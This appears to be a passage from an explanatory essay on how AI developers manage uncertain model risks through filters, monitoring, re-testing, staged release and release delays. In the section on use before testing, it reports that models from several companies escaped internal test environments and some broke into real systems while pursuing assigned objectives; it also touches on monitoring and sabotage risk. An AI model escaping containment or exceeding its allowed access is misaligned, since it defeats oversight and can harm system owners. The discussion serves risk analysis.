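A developer can also release a model with the protections a dangerous one would need, without settling whether it is dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this either. The protections, which Anthropic had planned for that level of danger, include filters that check requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the weights.

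In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. The company still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

The main advantage of this approach is that testers can attack a filter a thousand times now and count how often it fails, whereas they can't count the abilities a model might show next year. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens also remains partly useful when someone finds a better scaffold.

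The developer has to decide how strong the filters should be, which depends on what the model can do. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Attackers keep adapting, and Anthropic does not guarantee that its protections will always hold.

Filters on customers' requests do not stop a model from causing harm while it works for its own developer. For that, companies need to restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computation.

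### Testing again after release

Re-testing shortens the time a developer relies on an out-of-date result. If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every six months and someone discovers a powerful new scaffold at a random moment in between, the average wait for the next report is three months. Publishing every three months would reduce the average wait to six weeks.

The rules for earlier re-tests mostly concern new models. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Google DeepMind compares each later version with the last one it fully assessed, usually after a round of post-training. A new scaffold for an unchanged model would not necessarily trigger either process, though it could improve the model's abilities more than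 a new version does.

Google DeepMind tries to fill this gap by monitoring how people use its models and by studying incidents. This can reveal dangerous uses that no tester thought of, but only after someone has tried them. Monitoring may also miss a careful criminal, who would try to make each request look innocent.

Re-testing is useful only if the developer can act on the result. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter, limit the model's tools or withdraw it. These options also let the developer release a model in stages.

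### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model to a few trusted organisations, watch how they use it, and then gradually give more people access. Anthropic began this way with Claude Mythos Preview. As in a flight test, each step exposes more people to the risk, and the developer can stop or go back.

Staged release limits how much harm a wrong prediction can do, so it does not depend on predicting the danger. It also gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses the model finds. Google DeepMind considers the size of a release for this reason, and may let a few trusted testers use a model before its full assessment.

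The early stages of a release can still give false reassurance. Fifty carefully chosen companies are unlikely to include anyone who wants to build a weapon, so a month without incidents is weak evidence of what a million strangers will do. Withdrawing a model also can't undo some harm. If the model has already told an attacker how to break into a hospital's computers, the attacker can still use those instructions after the developer switches it off.

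Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Google DeepMind cites the removal of safeguards as a reason to protect weights from theft, but would allow an open release if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

In the example, the weights of a published model no longer grow from 100 units to 400, but the allowance for elicitation must cover an indefinite period. The developer needs much stronger evidence before publishing a model, because a clean result has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the file, whereas a closed model's result only has to hold until the next test.

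### Use before any test

A company's own staff are often a model's first users, though staged release usually refers to customers. Google DeepMind's framework requires a full assessment before the first outside release. If a model's capabilities reach a dangerous level for misuse, the company has to judge its safeguards adequate before releasing it, but not before employees use it or developers train it further. For risks connected with AI research, the rule also covers high-risk internal use.

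Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. The company can deploy such a model between two Risk Reports and explain the decision in the next one. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a separate review before internal deployment. One limit the report lists for its analysis is that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

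No review of a finished model can come before all use of it. During reinforcement learning, a model may be running programs and using tools while its abilities are still growing. Evaluating a model also means using it. Johnson writes that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped from internal test environments, and that some had broken into real systems while pursuing their assigned objective. A test meant to reveal a hazard can therefore cause the harm, as a flutter test can.

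An undetected problem in a model matters more when that model helps build the next one, because it could affect the successor. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model helps to develop another. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait first. By the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, two weeks is about enough time for a careful round of tests, but it is much too short for outsiders to discover better scaffolds.

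EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy on the speed of research, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### What caution costs

The obvious objection is that these precautions have definite drawbacks, while no test has found the danger they are meant to avoid. Delays hold up useful work in medicine and science, and filters sometimes block legitimate researchers. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Nolan, although no incident prompted the decision. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

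Caution by one company may not make the world safer, because if careful developers stop and others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safety measures, though it remains free to pause at other times. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that democratic countries must not let authoritarian ones build powerful AI first.

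Defenders of caution reply that some harms are so large that companies should guard against them before they occur. OpenAI says that past experience is a poor guide to a new kind of risk, so a company may need significant safeguards against harm that has never happened. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A delay that costs $200 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion harm by more than 0.1 percentage points.

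That is a strong reply, but nobody can measure the chance of harm that accurately, and a company could use the same calculation to justify another six weeks, and then another. A delay should make harm less likely, and simply waiting does little if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Delay is easier to defend when the company uses the time to repair a filter that testers have shown to be weak, because it can check whether the repair worked.

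Delaying may also hurt companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. In January 2027, the company will review its progress on safety and security, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied.
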